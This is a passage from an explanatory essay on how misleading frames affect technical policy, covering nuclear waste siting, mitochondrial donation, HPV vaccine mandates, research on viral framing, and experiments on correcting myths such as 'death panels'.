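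Distrust helps explain why Nevada kept opposing the project, though it did not win those votes in Washington. States often accept unpopular projects after bargaining over money and safeguards. The 1987 amendment offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if it gave up its right to object, but Nevada refused. It had little reason to bargain with a federal government it expected to break its promises, and a governor who made a deal would have faced voters who opposed the project four to one.

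The government spent about $15 billion on the failed site. It had also contracted with power companies to start collecting their spent fuel by January 31, 1998, and the companies sued when it missed that date. By 2024 taxpayers had paid them about $11 billion in damages, and the Department of Energy expected to owe tens of billions more. A fund that electricity customers paid into for decades to finance a repository holds well over $40 billion.

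In January 2010, shortly before the Department of Energy asked to withdraw its application, the Obama administration appointed a Blue Ribbon Commission to find another approach. The commission's January 2012 report recommended consent-based siting, in which communities volunteer, negotiate terms and can withdraw. It also proposed a new organisation to take over the department's work. Congress never enacted the plan.

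Two private companies then tried to open temporary storage sites, one in Texas and one in New Mexico, and both states passed laws against them. Texas also challenged the NRC's licence for the Texas site in court, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against the state 6–3. The majority said Texas could not sue because it had not properly become a party to the licensing case, and left open whether the NRC may license such sites at all. Later that year Holtec still gave up its planned New Mexico site because of the state's opposition, despite having a federal licence.

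### Paying people and asking them

Offering money can even make a community less willing to accept waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration for a repository for low- and medium-level waste, and 50.8% said they would accept the repository. When the same people were asked whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament also paid every resident a yearly sum, which varied from about $2,200 to $6,500, only 24.6% said yes.

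The size of the payment made no difference. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many people had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, but saw it as a bad deal once they were offered payment.

One weakness of the design is that each person answered the question without money first, so some may have reacted to the sudden change in the offer or wanted to show the interviewer that they could not be bought. The questions were also hypothetical. Still, half the village was willing to take the waste without payment, although about 40% of the residents thought there was a considerable risk of a serious accident, so fear did not automatically lead to refusal. The surrounding canton was less willing, and its voters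 rejected the repository in 1995 and 2002.

The same effect does not explain Nevada's refusal. Most Nevadans thought they should not have to take the waste at all, so they had no comparable sense of duty for money to displace.

Finland and Sweden gave municipalities the right to refuse a repository from the start. In Finland, the municipality has an absolute veto, which it can use before the government and parliament approve a site. The waste company Posiva studied four sites in detail during the 1990s, then applied to build at Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. The local council agreed by 20 votes to 7 in 2000, and parliament approved the choice by 159 to 3 in 2001. Digging started in 2004 on Onkalo, the tunnels that became the repository. Finland also bans imports of nuclear waste for disposal, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs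 operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026), so residents did not have to worry about receiving other countries' waste.

The Finnish government granted Onkalo an operating licence on October 22, 2026, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository. The regulator was due to give its opinion by the end of 2023 but took until August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The regulator must still inspect the facility before burial can begin. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) expects the first disposal in early 2027, but Posiva has given no detailed schedule.

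Sweden's experience was less smooth. Protesters stopped early test drilling, so in 1992 the waste company SKB invited municipalities to volunteer for a study. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, volunteered but then voted no in referendums, and SKB left. It then compared sites in Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both had nuclear plants, and in 2009 chose Forsmark in Östhammar because the rock was better. SKB and its owners also agreed to invest in both communities, with about three quarters of the money going to Oskarshamn, which was not chosen, so the money was hard to see as a bribe for taking the waste.

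A Swedish court then advised against approval in 2018 because of doubts about how quickly the copper canisters might corrode. After further study, Östhammar's council consented in 2020 and the government approved the repository in 2022. Construction started in January 2025, and SKB expects to begin burying fuel in the late 2030s.

These examples support the Blue Ribbon Commission's advice, but other factors may have contributed. Both host communities already lived beside reactors and depended on the industry for jobs, and Finns and Swedes generally trust their governments more than Americans do. Local governments with a veto may also use it. In England in 2013, Cumbria County Council overruled two borough councils that wanted to continue the search for a repository site. Nevada is similarly divided, since Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is, has supported the licensing process that the state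 opposes. The outcome of consent-based siting therefore depends heavily on whose consent is required.

### States that volunteered

By 2026, states were competing for projects that include nuclear waste. Early that year, the Department of Energy invited them to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine fuel factories, reprocessing plants and disposal, and possibly reactors and data centres. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026) reports that the department chose five contenders in July and picked Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma in early December to start drafting host agreements.

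Utah had spent years fighting a temporary store on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation, and Tennessee had objected to one at Oak Ridge in the 1980s. Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, reports that pairing waste with new reactors is weakening political resistance. Nuclear power's public image has also improved. If distrust of the Department of Energy fully explained Nevada's resistance, these states should have stayed away too, because the same department is in charge. A state's ability to apply, bargain and withdraw seems to matter at least as much as its trust in the department.

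The enthusiasm has not yet been seriously tested. KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026) reports that the five finalists agreed to take waste from around the country, but the memorandums they signed are non-binding, according to Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026). The Energy Department also cannot build a permanent repository for commercial fuel anywhere but Yucca Mountain unless Congress changes the 1987 amendment.

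The programme's name could itself mislead. A resident who heard only "innovation campus" would probably not guess that it might include permanent burial of other states' waste. The department does disclose this in its July announcement, which lists "final disposition of used nuclear fuel" among the planned activities. But the department also promises up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs, and none of the five governors quoted in the announcement mentions waste. If residents support a campus because they think it is only a factory and a power station, many may change their minds when they learn about the waste, and they will have a fair complaint about how officials presented the campus.

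Oklahoma has been more open. Focal News' *Oklahoma Wins Bid for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus, DOE Announces* (2026) reports that the state's proposal emphasises disposal in boreholes thousands of feet deep, and that a former state energy secretary has said some of the waste could come from elsewhere. Six towns have expressed interest, but the state has not chosen a location. The agreements that officials are now drafting will determine whether the chosen town could still refuse after seeing test drilling results, as Östhammar could.

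## Which features predict that a frame will override technical content?

The features that help a frame spread mostly differ from those that make lawmakers give in to it. A shocking phrase about an unfamiliar subject can become famous without changing policy. Lawmakers seem more likely to give in when they would lose little by dropping a provision and nobody they trust will fight for it. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of cases, most of which became well known because something went wrong.

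### Learning only from disasters

The most famous examples cannot show on their own why frames override technical content. They probably have a frightening phrase, a complicated proposal and a distrustful public in common, but those features might be just as common in debates where the proposal survived. If so, they would not explain why the other proposals failed.

Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because of how they turned out. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates it with the claim that repressing labour helps a country grow. Many scholars had drawn that conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept workers and unions under tight control. Geddes scored labour repression across the developing world and compared the scores with growth between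 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but 7% in the full sample, where countries that repressed workers more grew very slightly slower.

Research on framing has the same weakness. *Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an early paper from the study of 98 lobbying issues, points out that most scholars pick one issue, or a few, and that those who look for a framing effect nearly always find one. The paper's random sample avoids this problem, but only four of its issues were even partly reframed, too few to show what reframed issues have in common. In the only complete reframing, phone companies were asking Congress to abolish a tax on telephone bills, but the economy weakened and legislators decided they needed the money. Clever wording had little to do with the change. Specialists had also argued about most of the sampled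 issues for years, so the sample is poor evidence about new issues.

Picking five or six cases at random would not help much, because very small random samples can easily be unrepresentative (Seawright and Gerring, 2008, *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*). It would be better to look for contrasts, such as a vivid frame that failed, or two similar proposals that had different outcomes.

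### "Three-parent babies"

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Researchers at Newcastle University developed a way to prevent this. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from both, and put the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets about 0.1% of its DNA from the donor and the rest from its parents.

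British newspapers called the result a "three-parent baby". The child does have DNA from three people, but a reasonable listener might also think the child takes after all three or has three legal parents. In fact, the donor's DNA does not affect things like the child's looks, and British law does not treat the donor as a parent. The label is therefore misleading in much the same way as "death tax".

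In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the procedure by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48, despite the spread of the label and weak public support. *Rendered invisible?* (Haimes and Taylor, 2015) found the label in the titles of official reports of parliamentary debates and in the speeches of most people who took part. A poll before the vote found 20% in favour, 41% against and 39% with no view, according to Medical Xpress' *Britain authorises three-parent babies* (2015).

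Supporters had prepared for this vote for years. Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015) describe the history in *Research into Policy*, although as members of the Newcastle team they had an obvious interest in the result. Parliament changed the law in 2008 so that ministers could later permit the technique by regulation. An expert panel reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, supported it in 2012. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), then consulted the public, and the Department of Health consulted again on the draft regulations in 2014. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2015* (2015), the minister listed these reviews in the Commons debate and stressed that the panel's members had no direct or commercial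 interest in the outcome.

The HFEA's consultation included workshops that people attended twice, first to learn the background and then to debate the ethics. The Newcastle team's *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation* reports that the consultation found general support, along with some strong objections. The contrast with the poll may mean people became more favourable as they learned more, but it may also reflect what the organisers chose to tell them.

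There is some reason to suspect that supporters of mitochondrial donation overcame the misleading "three-parent" frame partly with a reassuring one that was also somewhat misleading. The consultation reports stressed how little DNA the donor contributes and maintained that it would not affect any essential characteristic. Chan (2015), who wanted the technique legalised, calls that an overstatement in *A bioethics for all seasons*, since the technique was meant to change the child's health. People involved in the consultation had deliberately kept the discussion of mitochondrial DNA away from parenthood because they feared the "three-parent tag". Haimes and Taylor (2017), in *Sharpening the cutting edge*, call even the name "mitochondrial donation" erroneous, because the doctors move the parents' DNA into another woman's egg.

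The long consultation may not explain the result, because Parliament had other reasons not to give in. The government, medical charities and families who had lost children to the disease all supported the change. MPs had a free vote, so they did not have to follow a party line. They also could not amend the regulations, so nobody could offer to delete an awkward clause and pass the rest.

The United States, by contrast, blocked the Newcastle technique. In December 2015 Congress put a clause in a spending bill that stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any treatment that makes heritable genetic changes to embryos, and it has renewed the ban repeatedly. The ban's sponsors were more worried about gene editing. The two countries differ in many ways, including the politics of abortion, but the comparison at least shows that the technology itself did not determine the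 outcome.

The first British results appeared in July 2025. Of 22 women who had begun or completed the treatment, seven had given birth to eight healthy babies (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025, *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*; Newcastle Hospitals, *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment*). None of the babies showed signs of mitochondrial disease. Three had other health problems, according to the Genomics Education Programme, and it is not clear whether the procedure contributed to them.

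Opponents had also predicted a slide towards "designer babies". That has not happened in Britain, where the regulator still decides each case and had approved 35 patients by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). But Liu (2026), in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, a Chinese summary of a *Nature* investigation, reports that clinics in several other countries now sell the technique as an infertility treatment, with very little evidence that it works. These clinics did not need British permission, so they only weakly support the prediction.

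### Two vaccines

Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, and vaccines can prevent both. During the 1990s, American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school, and hardly anyone objected. After the FDA approved an HPV vaccine in 2006, dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it too, and all but one refused. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, argue that the responses differed mainly because of how the public first heard about each vaccine.

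Merck applied for fast approval of Gardasil, its HPV vaccine. This initially limited the vaccine to girls and women, because only they were known to face a serious enough risk, from cervical cancer. Merck then paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. Public health boards normally make that decision, and few people notice. Merck's main partner in the campaign was Women in Government, a group that many religious conservatives distrusted because it supported sex education and opposed restrictions on abortion.

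The press was soon writing about a "promiscuity vaccine" and a "slut shot". These phrases suggested that HPV vaccination would encourage girls to have sex, which later evidence did not support. For example, a 2012 study by Robert Bednarczyk and colleagues compared the medical records of about 1,400 girls and found no sign that vaccinated girls were more sexually active.

Merck had also agreed to contribute to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered the state to require the vaccine. After reporters discovered the contribution, the Texas legislature repealed the order, and Merck stopped lobbying for mandates in February 2007. Only Virginia's legislature passed a mandate, after Merck agreed to build a factory in the state.

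Kahan proposes that people judge a disputed risk partly by what their own social group thinks. He and his colleagues tested this in *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?* (2010). Participants who read balanced information about the vaccine became more divided along cultural lines. Others read arguments from fictional experts whose values they could guess. The division grew when the experts took the positions participants would expect from people with those values, and disappeared when they took the opposite positions.

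The experiment supports the idea that signs of group conflict make people harder to persuade. But it measured opinions, not legislators' votes, and other differences between the vaccines complicate the comparison. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, and doctors came to give the vaccine mostly to infants, so parents had less reason to think about sex. Gardasil was also expensive and new. Some public health experts thought a mandate was premature, and a reasonable legislator could object to a drug company paying for a campaign to make its own product compulsory.

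In 2015, Rhode Island's health department used the normal administrative route to add the HPV vaccine to the list of vaccines required for school, and the rule survived protests from parents. That makes it harder to argue that Americans would have rejected any HPV mandate, however it was introduced.

However, an administrative route avoids controversy only as long as the body in charge of it does. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal committee that recommends vaccines. In December their replacements voted to stop recommending that every newborn get the hepatitis B vaccine. Kahan and Landrum's example of an uncontroversial vaccine had become controversial, although the disease had not changed.

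### What makes a frame spread

The best experiments on what makes people repeat a story used urban legends. In 2001 Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg tested more and less disgusting versions of the same legends. In one, a man finds a dead rat in his drink, either before he tastes it or after he has swallowed something lumpy. People were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions. Legends with more disgusting details also appeared on more websites. In 2014 Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas found a similar preference, and people in their study were also keener to read the disgusting versions and remembered them better.

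Moral outrage may similarly help a frame spread. William Brady and colleagues studied more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change for a 2017 article. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets, mostly from people on the same political side. In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn applied the method to other collections of tweets and got inconsistent results. In some, tweets with more of the letters X, Y and Z also seemed to spread further, which suggests that the method can find meaningless patterns. Brady and Jay Van Bavel later pooled 27 analyses and found a smaller effect of about 13% per word.

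Campaigners also trust stories about a single victim, but there is little reason to think that a named victim is what makes a frame succeed. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But a 2023 replication with about 1,000 people found no such difference, and an earlier meta-analysis had found an average effect close to zero. Palin's reference to her baby probably still made her post more memorable.

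The evidence for fear is stronger. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarised a decade of research in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new they are and whether those exposed can control them. Most of these qualities fell into two groups. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfair. "Unknown risk" covers those that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted the government to restrict it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

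Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the original study in *What makes risk acceptable?* and found that dread mattered even more than before, and that it depended more on whether people choose the risk and can control it. This may help explain why McCaughey's claim that counselling would be compulsory was so effective. However, the study was about hazards rather than slogans, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

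Technical proposals may also be vulnerable because most people have no settled view of them. In 1980 the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson distinguished "easy" issues from "hard" ones. An easy issue is symbolic, concerns goals rather than methods, and has long been debated in public, so people can respond on gut feeling. A hard issue requires them to work out which policy would get them what they want. Their examples from the 1972 presidential election were racial desegregation (easy) and how to leave Vietnam (hard). People who voted on the easy issue knew no more about politics than people who did not vote on issues at all.

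The "death panel" charge replaced a hard issue, whether Medicare should pay for an extra consultation, with an easy one, whether officials should decide who deserves to live. Carmines and Stimson used the distinction between hard and easy issues to explain how people choose candidates, so applying it to policy frames goes beyond their evidence. The "three-parent baby" label made a similar replacement but failed to override the technical content.

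A true element in the text makes a frame harder to rebut, but a frame doesn't seem to need one to spread. The "death panel" charge spread with almost nothing in the bill to support it. Nyhan points out that such a claim can be especially hard to answer because the bill contains nothing its sponsors could amend in response.

It also helped the charge that one party had a reason to repeat it. Nyhan lists 17 prominent statements of the claim between July 16 and August 14, 2009, all from conservative commentators, a conservative newspaper or Republican politicians. Most appeared in conservative media, but opponents also brought the claim to a wider audience. In the ten days after Palin's post, network and cable news programmes mentioned death panels more than 154 times.

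### What makes lawmakers give in

Lawmakers can ignore a famous frame if they would lose more by giving in than by resisting. Senators negotiating the 2009 health bill could drop the counselling payment and lose almost nothing else they wanted. State legislators could reject an HPV mandate without taking the vaccine away from anyone, and by 2023 about three quarters of American teenagers had received at least one dose. But if British MPs had given in to the "three-parent baby" frame in 2015, families would have lost the treatment altogether.

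Organised defenders can also help prevent a frame from overriding technical content. In a dispute over fuel economy standards that Berry and colleagues studied, lobbyists on each side watched for any new argument from the other. Washington's slow procedures usually give defenders time to respond, but they have much less time when an opponent suddenly offers an amendment before a vote.

Whether people believe a policy's defenders matters more than how many defenders it has. Merck was rich and determined, and its involvement probably made things worse. The American Medical Association had more credibility when it defended paying for end-of-life counselling in 2009, but the payment was a minor part of a bill that doctors cared about for other reasons. In Britain, the patients' families and the scientists had a single goal and no reason to trade it away.

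Trust in the responsible body is harder to assess. The HFEA had regulated fertility treatment since 1991, and Chan thinks the system it belongs to had mostly produced effective policy. By contrast, distrust of the Department of Energy helped keep Nevada opposed to Yucca Mountain for decades. Congress still approved the site in 2002, so distrust makes lawmakers give in only if the distrustful people have power over them.

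The venue helps determine who has that power. A health board can add a vaccine without a public vote, but a legislator who supports a mandate has to defend it at the next election. This does not mean that specialists should decide everything, since parents have a legitimate interest in what schools require, and keeping a decision away from elected politicians can protect a bad policy from fair criticism. A public vote also does not always favour the frame, as the votes in both Houses of Parliament showed.

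### The cases side by side

The table compares six proposals that faced a misleading frame. It leaves out the hepatitis B vaccine because no comparable frame caught on in the 1990s. The upper rows list features that might help a frame spread, and the lower rows list those that might make decision-makers give in.

| | End-of-life counselling, 2009 | HPV school mandates, 2007 | GM labels in California, 2012 | Yucca Mountain, 2002 | Mitochondrial donation, 2015 | Estate tax, since 2001 |
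|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frame** | "Death panel" | "Promiscuity vaccine" | $400 grocery bill | "Mobile Chernobyl" | "Three-parent baby" | "Death tax" |
| Victim or moral violation | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Dread or unfamiliarity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| True element | Slight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No earlier public understanding | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
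| Partisan sponsor | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Cheap to drop | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| No strong defender | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Low trust in responsible body | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Who decided | Senate committee | State legislatures | Voters | Congress | Parliament | Congress |
| **Did the frame decide the outcome?** | Probably | Possibly | Cannot tell | No | No | Probably not |

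"Three-parent baby" spread widely, as expected of a frame with almost every feature that should help one spread. Lawmakers did not give in to it, which also fits, because it had none of the features that should make them do so. An element of truth and a sense of dread appear both in frames that succeeded and in frames that failed, so neither helps much in predicting an override. Whether decision-makers could drop the provision without losing much matches the outcomes best, and the lack of a strong defender also fits fairly well.

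These ratings involve a lot of judgement, and anyone making them already knows how each debate ended. If the Senate had kept the counselling payment, an analyst might well have called the American Medical Association a strong defender and rated that feature "No".

Even perfect ratings would not be enough to calculate probabilities. Suppose we leave out California, where the result is unclear, and the frame was decisive in two of the remaining five cases. A feature unrelated to the outcome that appears in two of the five would have a one-in-ten chance of appearing in exactly those two. With nine such features, the chance that at least one would match the outcomes perfectly is about 61% (1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61). The neat result for cheap provisions could therefore be a coincidence.

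This idea has better support than the table. It fits what is known about how politicians avoid blame, and in 2009 a senator publicly cited the risk of misinterpretation when the committee dropped the provision. The table doesn't show that a frightening frame has a two-in-five chance of defeating a proposal, because its cases were chosen for being interesting rather than typical. A fairer test would use a case that played no part in choosing the features, such as SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

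## Do corrections and counterframes work?

Corrections usually make people less likely to believe a false claim, but this effect shrinks within weeks, and corrections do less to restore support for the policy the claim was about. A counterframe, which answers an opponent's frame with another frame, works best when people hear both at about the same time.

For several years, many researchers and journalists believed that correcting a political myth could strengthen it. One of the experiments behind that belief used the "death panel" charge.

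### The correction that seemed to backfire

In March 2011, a year after the Affordable Care Act became law, Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel showed 948 Americans a mock news article about Palin's claim (*The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*). Some of them, chosen at random, read a version with an extra final paragraph explaining that non-partisan experts had concluded Palin was wrong, that the counselling was voluntary and that no bill contained a panel to judge anyone's productivity. Everyone then said whether they thought Obama's original plan would have created panels with the power to deny care to individual elderly patients. The researchers had also asked people to rate Palin from 0 to 100 and to answer five factual questions about politics, such as how long a senator's term lasts.

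The correction reduced belief in the panels among people who knew little about politics and felt neutral or warm towards Palin, and among knowledgeable people who disliked her. But knowledgeable people who rated her at about 79 or higher became more likely to believe in the panels, and those in this group who felt warmest towards her also became more opposed to the law.

That last result rests on a three-way interaction, in which the effect of the correction depended on how people felt about Palin, and that dependence varied with how much they knew. Detecting such a pattern takes far more people than detecting an average effect. Only 19% of the sample, or about 180 people, answered four or five of the questions correctly. The average rating of Palin was 35, so probably few of those 180 were ardent admirers, and those few were split between the two versions of the article. The estimate for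 them came from a statistical model of all 948 people, which assumes that the effect changes steadily with both knowledge and feelings about Palin.

The study's result is more credible because the researchers had predicted the pattern and the sample's views of the law closely matched national polls. It justified running a larger experiment, but it was weak grounds for advising campaigners not to address myths.

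### What became of the backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler first reported a backfire effect in 2010, when conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the same effect on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and never found it. An earlier draft, described by Poynter (2016), covered 36 topics and found one backfire, on Iraq's weapons. That backfire disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply.

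Resistance to the corrections varied only slightly with people's politics. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections moved beliefs towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

These experiments did not single out knowledgeable admirers of one politician, so they do not directly refute the Palin result. They also measured beliefs immediately after the correction. But other researchers have also struggled to find a backfire. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies that failed to find one, including at least one by Nyhan and Reifler. Where backfires have appeared, they have been in subgroups that differed from study to study, which is much the pattern chance would produce.

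Nyhan has changed his mind about backfires. In 2019 he and Reifler joined Wood and Porter to test corrections of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. Trump's supporters accepted the corrections but liked him no less. In a 2021 article, Nyhan argued that backfires are too rare to explain why political myths last. He wrote that a better explanation is that corrections wear off while politicians and the media keep repeating the claim. That would help explain why as many people believed in death panels in 2014 as in 2010.

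### Who makes the correction

Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested whether it matters who delivers a correction. In May 2010 he assigned 1,701 American adults to five groups. One group read nothing, and another read a news story that quoted McCaughey and Grassley on the dangers of the health bill. The other three read the same story with a correction that cited the American Medical Association and AARP, a lobby for older people. For one of these three groups, the story ended with Johnny Isakson, a Republican senator, calling the claim "nuts", and for another it ended with Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman, calling it "a blatant lie".

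Berinsky then asked whether the reforms required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss options including euthanasia. The table shows the share of each group who said no. "Attentive" readers are those who passed two checks on whether they were reading the instructions. Only they were eligible for the second survey.

| What people read | Everyone | Attentive readers | Attentive readers, a week later |
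|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| The rumour | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| The rumour and a non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% |

All three corrections did better than the rumour alone. The Republican's correction did best, and among attentive readers it did best with both Democrats and Republicans. Berinsky thinks this is because people learn more from a politician who speaks against his own side's interest than from one who says what everybody expects.

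The correction from Isakson, the Republican, may not have worked better than the others. In the full sample the three corrections were statistically indistinguishable, and even among attentive readers the gap between Isakson's and Blumenauer's could be due to chance. The *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform* also show that only Isakson's version mentioned that three Republicans had sponsored a similar bill, which might have persuaded people no matter who said it. On a second question, which used the words "death panels", 44% of Republicans rejected the claim whether they had read Isakson's correction or Blumenauer's.

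Correcting people's beliefs did not reliably restore their support. Among attentive readers, the reforms were supported by 51% of those who read nothing, 42% of those who read only the rumour, 48% of those who read the rumour and Isakson's correction, and 37% of those who read the rumour and Blumenauer's. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the one between the Isakson and Blumenauer groups probably isn't. A sponsor who defends his own bill may convince people of the facts while also reminding them which party wants it.

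The corrections had weakened after a week. People who had read the rumour with the non-partisan correction now rejected the rumour slightly less often than people who had read neither, although that gap too could be chance. Silence only helps if people would otherwise never hear the rumour, and by mid-August 2009 most Americans had heard it. It is therefore fairer to compare people who read a correction with people who read the rumour alone. The Isakson group still rejected the rumour 15 points more often than those people did.

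Republican corrections like Isakson's are rare. Berinsky examined 52 evening television news stories that mentioned death panels between 2009 and 2012. All but 7% corrected the claim, but only 10% included a correction from a Republican. The myth survived despite many corrections, mostly from journalists and Democrats.

### Why a corrected claim lingers

A claim can keep influencing people's judgement after they accept that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read bulletins about a warehouse fire. An early bulletin mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke. They did so less often when the correction came with evidence of another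 cause, such as arson.

One explanation is that people build a story of what happened, and a bare denial leaves part of it unexplained. They would rather keep a discredited cause than have none. Another is that people store the claim and its correction as separate memories and sometimes recall only the claim.

So the resident who learns that the school will stay open may still like the shelter a little less than before the rumour. The political scientist Emily Thorson found such "belief echoes" in experiments published in 2016. Readers who saw a false charge against a politician corrected immediately, and believed the correction, still thought less of him than readers who had never seen the charge. These echoes are usually small. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of how false information continues to influence people after it is corrected, and found that corrections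 removed most, but not quite all, of its effect.

The warehouse experiment suggests that a correction works better when it replaces the false explanation with a true one. "There are no death panels" leaves people wondering why a health bill mentioned dying at all. A better correction would add that Medicare did not pay doctors for the hour it takes to discuss end-of-life care with a patient, and that the bill would have paid them for it.

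### Does denying a myth spread it?

Familiar statements are easier to process, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. A denial has to mention the myth, so it might make the myth more familiar and, once people forget the details, more believable. Berinsky cites an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues in which people read a government flyer listing "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine. Immediately afterwards, they sorted the statements almost perfectly. Half an hour later, they mistook myths for facts more often than facts for myths.

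Later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. In 2017 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that corrections worked better when they restated the false claim, probably because readers could see exactly what was wrong. *The Debunking Handbook*, a guide psychologists wrote for campaigners, warned in 2011 that mentioning a myth could reinforce it, but the 2020 edition told readers not to let that fear stop them from correcting myths.

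Berinsky's results were mixed. In July 2010, 56% of people who read only an accurate account of the bill rejected the euthanasia rumour, compared with 47% of those who read the rumour and a correction. In October, the figures were 54% for the accurate account alone and 60% for the rumour and correction. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Repetition without a correction looks more dangerous. In the October study, Berinsky made some people reread the rumour's false claim by asking them to identify who had said two of its lines. Among people who had seen no correction, 42% of those who reread the claim rejected the rumour, compared with 54% of those who did not reread it. Among people who had seen a correction, the gap was only four points, which could easily be chance.

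Campaigners can therefore safely name a myth that most people have already heard, as long as they put the refutation right next to it. The case for silence is stronger when a claim is still obscure, because a prominent denial may draw the attention of reporters who had ignored it.

### Replying with a counterframe

A correction can't counter a frame that contains no factual mistake, such as the complaint that a shelter burdens its neighbourhood. The only reply is to give people a reason to support the shelter that matters more to them than the burden.

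In the experiments described earlier, opposing frames cancelled out when people read them together, and the later one usually had more influence when weeks separated them. The second result would favour a campaign that waits, but participants could read only what the researchers gave them. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let some people choose what to read.

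The researchers gave 547 people articles about government health insurance in four weekly sessions. One frame favoured the policy by stressing inequality, and the other opposed it by stressing costs. Most participants read one frame in the first week and the opposite frame in the fourth. In between, some read nothing relevant, some read more of the first frame and some picked from 35 articles on various subjects. The table shows average support in the first and fourth weeks on a scale from 1 to 7. People who read neither frame stayed at about 4.9.

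| Between the first and last sessions | Inequality first, costs last | Costs first, inequality last |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing relevant | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 |
| Read more of the first frame | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 |
| Chose their own articles | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 |

People who read nothing between the two frames swung to whichever side they heard last. People who chose their own articles mostly stayed with the first frame, much as if a campaign had repeated it to them for two weeks. In each session they picked about one more article for that side than against it. They also became surer of their opinion and found the opposing articles less convincing when they later read them. But people who read both frames in the first week then chose evenly from the two sides.

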